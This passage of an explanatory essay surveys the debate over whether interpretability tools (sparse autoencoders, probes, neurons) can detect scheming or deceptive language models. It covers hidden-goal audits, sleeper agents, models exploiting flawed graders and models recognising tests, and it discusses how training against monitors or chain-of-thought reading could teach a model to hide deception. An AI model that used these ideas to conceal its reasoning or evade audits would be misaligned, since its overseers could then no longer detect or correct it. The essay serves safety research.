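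A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that a language model, unlike the animal network, can do a vast number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. It doesn't need an animal's height while parsing Latin, for example. It doesn't have room for a separate set of numbers for every task, so it reuses the same space. The SAE's dictionary is limited too. If it has to cover every task, it may have no room for a thousand animals and may instead represent the fifty useful numbers. The SAE might therefore separate a language model's tasks correctly, even if it would misdescribe a network that had only one task.

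Marks, Aaron Mueller and David Bau had trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and on a copy with randomised weights. If SAEs merely pick up patterns in the text, they should find good features in the randomised copy too, but they mostly didn't. Many of the copy's features responded to more than 10% of all tokens with no visible pattern, and the best detected single words. When the researchers left the layer that first converts words into numbers unrandomised, the best features grouped closely related words such as "make", "makes" and "making".

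Adam Jermyn reported a similar result from Anthropic, although Greenblatt noted that automated scoring there had separated the two cases less clearly. These tests show that an SAE's features depend on what the network has learned, not only on the text. They don't fully answer Bushnaq, because his animal network is also trained, and the SAE still has a feature for giraffes.

### Later evidence

SAEs moved Segerie more than most of the comments had. In his review of the post, he said he was "genuinely surprised" that they worked so well, since friends of his had tried the idea without success. This was why he no longer called feature enumeration hopeless. He still had a list of objections:

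- An SAE that captures only 65% of the variation in a model's activations yields a very poor copy of the model.
- Anthropic had used SAEs on its mid-sized model, Sonnet, and not on the larger Opus, because of the cost.
- If researchers train an SAE on a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, using only text without the trigger, they will not find a feature for deception.

Segerie thought that even a complete set of labels would not solve his original problem, because a model can know about lies without lying. He was more than 90% confident that he had been right about reverse engineering. He saw little progress there, and he thought the Mary-and-John circuit was still roughly the most interesting one found in a language model.

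Segerie also had to amend his claim, made in the conversation with Bushnaq, that researchers who studied the chess program AlphaZero had found no concepts that people didn't already know. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues later extracted new concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters. Segerie admired this work but thought it closer to a detailed study of the program's behaviour. Nanda was also impressed, and knew of no other case in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model.

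Nanda's view had changed by 2025. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the idea that people could fully understand a model "hasn't really panned out". He did not expect researchers ever to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it was not deceiving them, though he doubted that any other method could provide that guarantee either. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal", and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

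A comparison at Google DeepMind had made Nanda "a big convert to probes". Researchers tested SAEs against simpler techniques at spotting harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), including jailbreaks absent from the training examples. A probe caught about 99.9% of these requests. Nanda warned that people would be too impressed by this, because nobody had yet had much chance to try fooling the probe. SAEs have had successes too. In a contest at Anthropic, teams searched a model for a goal that researchers had hidden in it. The winner, who had an SAE and was working in New York, finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.

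Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

That October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire had argued that the field gave up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he returned to an image model in which he and Chris Olah had found what became the standard example of superposition, and concluded that they had misread the example. Ordinary improvements to the model's design made nearly every neuron in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. He also estimated that about 90% of neurons in a large language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He warned that this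 figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job.

The reaction was divided. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of the best models below 0.01%. The two percentages measure different things, since a neuron can have one main job without anyone knowing how the model uses it. Neither percentage measures loss recovered.

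Other evidence partly supports Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Part 2* (2026), they found in practical tests that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

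In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one test, on a model that switches on only some of its sub-networks for each token, they kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in those sub-networks and silenced the rest. The loss rose by only 2.9%, but the remaining neurons were still doing the computation. Shlegeris and Nanda had agreed in 2023 that finding the few parts that matter is not yet an explanation, because someone still has to say what those parts do.

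inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, then, an account of a single prediction gets longer as models grow.

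## Can looking inside a model reveal deception?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thought researchers were wrong to hope they could catch a scheming model by reading its internals, and only part of his case depended on how weak the tools were in 2023.

### Segerie's argument

Segerie's first point, which extends his complaint about the gun feature, is that a model can represent lying without lying itself. It needs that representation to predict what a dishonest character in a novel will say next.

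A model that would later betray its overseers may also have no plan to do so when it is inspected. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger, who had written that a factory cleaning robot need not have a plan for what to do if it someday finds itself in a jungle. Similarly, a model might have concluded only that pleasing its overseers is a good general way to gain influence, and it would need no explicit plan to betray them until an opportunity came up. Segerie added that a system could deceive people through the interaction of parts that are individually harmless.

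Many interpretability methods also start from a visible difference in a model's behavior. For example, researchers removed trees from computer-generated pictures of churches by finding the units that produced them and switching those units off. Segerie argued that nobody could study deception this way because, by definition, it doesn't change the outputs. This claim is too strong, because a deceptive model must behave differently in some situation or it would be harmless, and researchers can deliberately build models that do this.

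Finally, Segerie thought other methods were easier. He doubted that a network could take over the world in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. He thought the first human-level AIs would have to write out much of their reasoning to plan anything that complicated, and people could read it. Fabien Roger, who had described this idea in detail, gave it a 20% chance of being right, while Segerie gave it closer to 60%. Segerie also wanted regulations and training methods that would keep models reasoning in plain English. In the meantime, he suggested checking a model's answers for consistency, building small deceptive models to study, and watching for the prerequisites of scheming, such as long-term goals and a model's awareness of its own situation.

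Segerie also borrowed a worry from Rohin Shah about what happens after an audit. If the model is fine, the audit has changed nothing. If it is dangerous, its developer holds it back, but a less careful developer may release something similar. The worry is fair, but it applies equally to behavioural audits.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger objected that Segerie had quoted his view that deception is hard to detect with interpretability but left out his view that the alternatives are even harder. He favoured studying deception in other ways, but studying it doesn't show developers how to discourage it, and he thought they would need to do both.

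He was sceptical of relying on the chain of thought because a model need not write down its deception in any legible form. Even if it did, the developer would still have to respond, and training the model not to write such things might only make it better at hiding them. He hoped interpretability might let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they want.

That last step has the same weakness Hubinger saw in the rival method. As Segerie had objected, a model trained against an interpretability tool partly learns to fool it. Hubinger's argument therefore supports using a model's internals to detect deception more than it supports using them to train deception away.

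Nanda is more hopeful about the chain of thought. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he granted that it can misrepresent a model's real reasoning, but argued that a model working at the limit of its ability probably needs it to store intermediate steps. A commenter on Nanda's post who works on AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is scheming) agreed that reading the chain of thought is a great method when available. But the commenter thought it reasonably likely that the models people most need to control will reason in some internal form instead, and had designed research on the assumption that nobody can read their reasoning. In his later review, Segerie gave a 70–90% chance that he had been right to predict models would reason in English.

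Hubinger also thought that developers would probably need interpretability to build good safety evaluations, which might become the main tool for governing AI. Later evidence has made this more plausible. The 2025 talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reported that deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules, reduced scheming thirtyfold in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. However, the models' awareness of their situation rose during the training, so the drop may partly reflect models getting better at noticing tests. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 54–80% of cases.

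Access to a model's internals can help when the model recognises that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on this awareness in Claude Sonnet, where researchers steered the model by adjusting its activations directly. This simple technique worked better than complex ones. The result supports Hubinger, since access to internals can improve a behavioural test, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to reverse-engineer the model.

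### What the unexplained part might contain

In the December 2023 dialogue with colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether mechanistic interpretability could ever provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming. He argued that if researchers explain only some of the model's components, the scheming could be in the others.

Even a complete explanation of a model might not show whether it is deceptive. Suppose researchers translated the whole model into a huge program whose variables all made sense, and each part did what they expected. The parts might still interact in ways that nobody foresaw and that amounted to scheming. Greenblatt thought researchers could rule this out only if the program had a very clean internal organisation, which he considered very unlikely.

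He therefore doubted that such evidence would ever make him cut the odds of deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten. For example, someone who puts the chance of scheming at 20% has odds of 1 to 4. A reassuring report that cuts those odds tenfold, to 1 to 40, lowers the chance to about 2.4%, which is useful but not a guarantee.

Greenblatt thought it could be much easier to provide evidence that a model is deceptive. If interpretability helped researchers write a prompt that led the model to attempt a takeover, they would have direct evidence. However, other methods that use the model's internals could be used instead.

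Buck Shlegeris argued that it would be hard to test interpretability tools in advance, because researchers would have to practise on models that someone had made deceptive on purpose. If the people making these models could use only simple training methods, the deception might be much easier to find than deception that arose naturally. If they could use any method, they might defeat tools that would have caught a naturally deceptive model. He didn't see how to design a test between these extremes.

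Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the dialogue, thought the important question was how much of the model would be involved in the scheming. If it was at least 1% of the circuits, he argued, and researchers could reliably recognise one when they saw it, then several hundred circuits chosen at random should normally be enough. The arithmetic supports him. If a share p of the circuits is involved and researchers inspect n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

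1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of circuits are involved in deception and researchers inspect 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. If only 0.01% are involved, the chance falls to about 3%, and researchers would have to inspect about 30,000 circuits to get back to 95%.

How reliably researchers recognise relevant circuits matters as much as how many circuits they inspect. If 1% of circuits are relevant but researchers recognise only one in ten of those, each inspection has a 0.1% chance of success, and 300 inspections will find at least one only about 26% of the time. Researchers may also flag harmless circuits by mistake. If they do so 1% of the time, 300 inspections of a perfectly honest model will produce about three false alarms.

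Dearnaley suggested a way to recognise the right circuits, using Segerie's first objection as a starting point. A model needs some mechanism for portraying people who lie about their intentions, and it might use the same mechanism when it schemes. Researchers could activate the mechanism with stories about such people and trace what it influences. This would not work if the model had a separate copy for its own use, because nobody would know what text activates the copy. In that case, Dearnaley proposed examining versions of the model saved throughout training to catch the copy forming, which he admitted would be laborious.

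A reader of Nanda's 2025 post proposed that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. One reply agreed in principle but pointed out that existing explanations fall far short of this. Another warned that a part people think they understand may still carry information they have missed.

### Features or probes?

Oliver Habryka suggested a more modest use, in which researchers could ask a model an innocuous question and check whether the neurons associated with murder and deception became active. He conceded that this would miss most forms of deception, but it might provide a warning when the chain of thought contained nothing suspicious.

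Shlegeris thought questioning the model would be simpler. Greenblatt would have trained a probe, which doesn't require anyone to decide which neurons or features are the right units. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, but said he would trust an SAE feature somewhat more if researchers could find one. He expected this to be hard because deception probably consists of many subtle features that blend into the model's general understanding of people.

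The best case for going beyond a probe is Sam Marks's example of "this is true" and "humans believe this", which may match on every example people can label. Marks suggested that an overseer could collect all the features that fit the labels and accept a statement only if every one of them marked it as true. As a precedent, he cited work on Waterbirds, a standard image task in which a classifier can be misled by irrelevant properties that happen to go with the right answer. Researchers worked out roughly which parts of an image model dealt with properties such as texture, colour and location, and switched off those most likely to mislead it. The resulting classifier worked better on new images, without better labels.

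Greenblatt suspected that the bird task was so easy that a model could still do it after losing a substantial part of itself. He repeatedly asked why a probe wouldn't do if a rough notion of truth is good enough. Another commenter gave a case where it might not. Suppose a model lies whenever any one of several features is active, and one of these never appears alone in the training examples. A probe may ignore that feature, but someone who examines the model's weights can see that it matters. The commenter added that searching for the probe's mistakes would also solve the problem. Marks showed that labels alone can be insufficient, but not that researchers need to start from a list of features rather than a probe.

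### Audits since 2025

Marks later led the study behind Anthropic's hidden-goal contest, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with Hubinger among his co-authors. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the system that graded its answers, even where the grading was wrong. Three of the four teams found this objective, using SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not find it.

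The successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success shows the value of access but doesn't establish that studying internals works better than behavioural methods. In one behavioural method from the study, auditors write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. A reader of Nanda's post was struck by how powerful this seemed, but warned that companies put far more effort into making commercial chatbots appear friendly, so such methods may work less well on them.

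OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a clearer example in favour of examining internals. Researchers compared GPT-4o with a version that had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. Both versions scored 0% on the main test for misaligned behaviour, but an SAE feature associated with toxic characters was noticeably more active in the altered version on the test's prompts. One commenter on Segerie's post cited this as proof that his "nowhere near" claim was no longer true.

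Here the internal signal detected a change that the main behavioural score missed. It is less clear whether it beat behavioural methods in general, since that score came from a single test and the researchers already knew what the model had learned. A more active toxic-character feature also doesn't show that the model was hiding a goal, so Segerie's distinction between knowing about something and doing it still applies.

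Other results are less favourable to labelled features. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a game to elicit strategic lying from 38 models, and examined SAE features in two models using insider-trading scenarios. Features automatically labelled as related to deception failed activation and steering tests, but the overall pattern of feature activity, without labels, helped distinguish compliant behaviour from deception.

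Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or having a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI investigator then tried to discover the behaviours with different sets of tools. The most effective were behavioural tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

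The training method also had a large effect. Models that learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and further training not to confess made models harder to audit. Shlegeris had predicted a similar difficulty, that success on an artificial schemer would depend partly on who built it and how.

Probes have done better than labelled features, at least in controlled tests. Segerie was very surprised by Anthropic's finding that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. He still wanted to know whether the result would extend to a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. Another commenter on Nanda's post pointed to a probe from Apollo Research that was 95–99% accurate at detecting strategic deception. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give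 more than 99% confidence on new generations of models and in unfamiliar situations.

In their November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still considered it unclear whether current mechanistic methods were suitable for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

### Revised views

By the time of his review, Segerie thought "out of reach" was a little too strong. He gave the claim his middle grade and proposed saying instead that auditing deception without interpretability is "currently much simpler". His evidence was that the first major audits of deception had come from outside interpretability, including a small demonstration by Apollo Research that used only prompts. The revised claim is easier to defend, and *AuditBench* has since supported it. But simpler methods may not be sufficient, especially if models are learning to recognise tests.

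Nanda's 2025 post responded to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped that looking inside models might let people systematically block all jailbreaks. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thought that people who argued this were making an "isolated demand for rigor", because they recognised that a model can fake its behaviour but did not hold interpretability to the same standard, although its tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

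Nanda expected that no current method would be highly reliable (loosely, 99.9% likely to stop a catastrophe) against a superintelligent system. He therefore recommended combining imperfect defences, with interpretability possibly catching some of what the others miss. For the powerful but less-than-superintelligent systems that will come first, interpretability probably wouldn't be his first choice, because reading the chain of thought looked easier. He was much less confident about what would happen if large numbers of AIs took over the research.

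*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers three general reasons for giving up on interpretability. The first is that, as cryptography implies, a network could in principle hide deception so well that no inspector would find it. The essay accepts this but points out that training produces only the kind of program a network can learn. People can prove useful things about many real programs, though not about every possible program.

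The second reason is that full understanding would take too much work. The essay replies that inspectors may not need it. An engineer can check whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel, because small-scale details affect the whole only through a few large-scale properties. If networks work like this, and only a couple of high-level behaviours are active at each token, then checking every token for deception could take little work. Greenblatt objected to these assumptions because he doubted that a model's parts would be so neatly organised.

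The essay is most sympathetic to the third reason, that interpretability will not be ready in time. It compares researchers to early twentieth-century physicists, who had many new ways to probe atoms but didn't yet know which findings were fundamental. Its author doesn't consider any of these hopeful stories more than 50% likely, and uses them only to argue that some fundamental interpretability research is worth doing.
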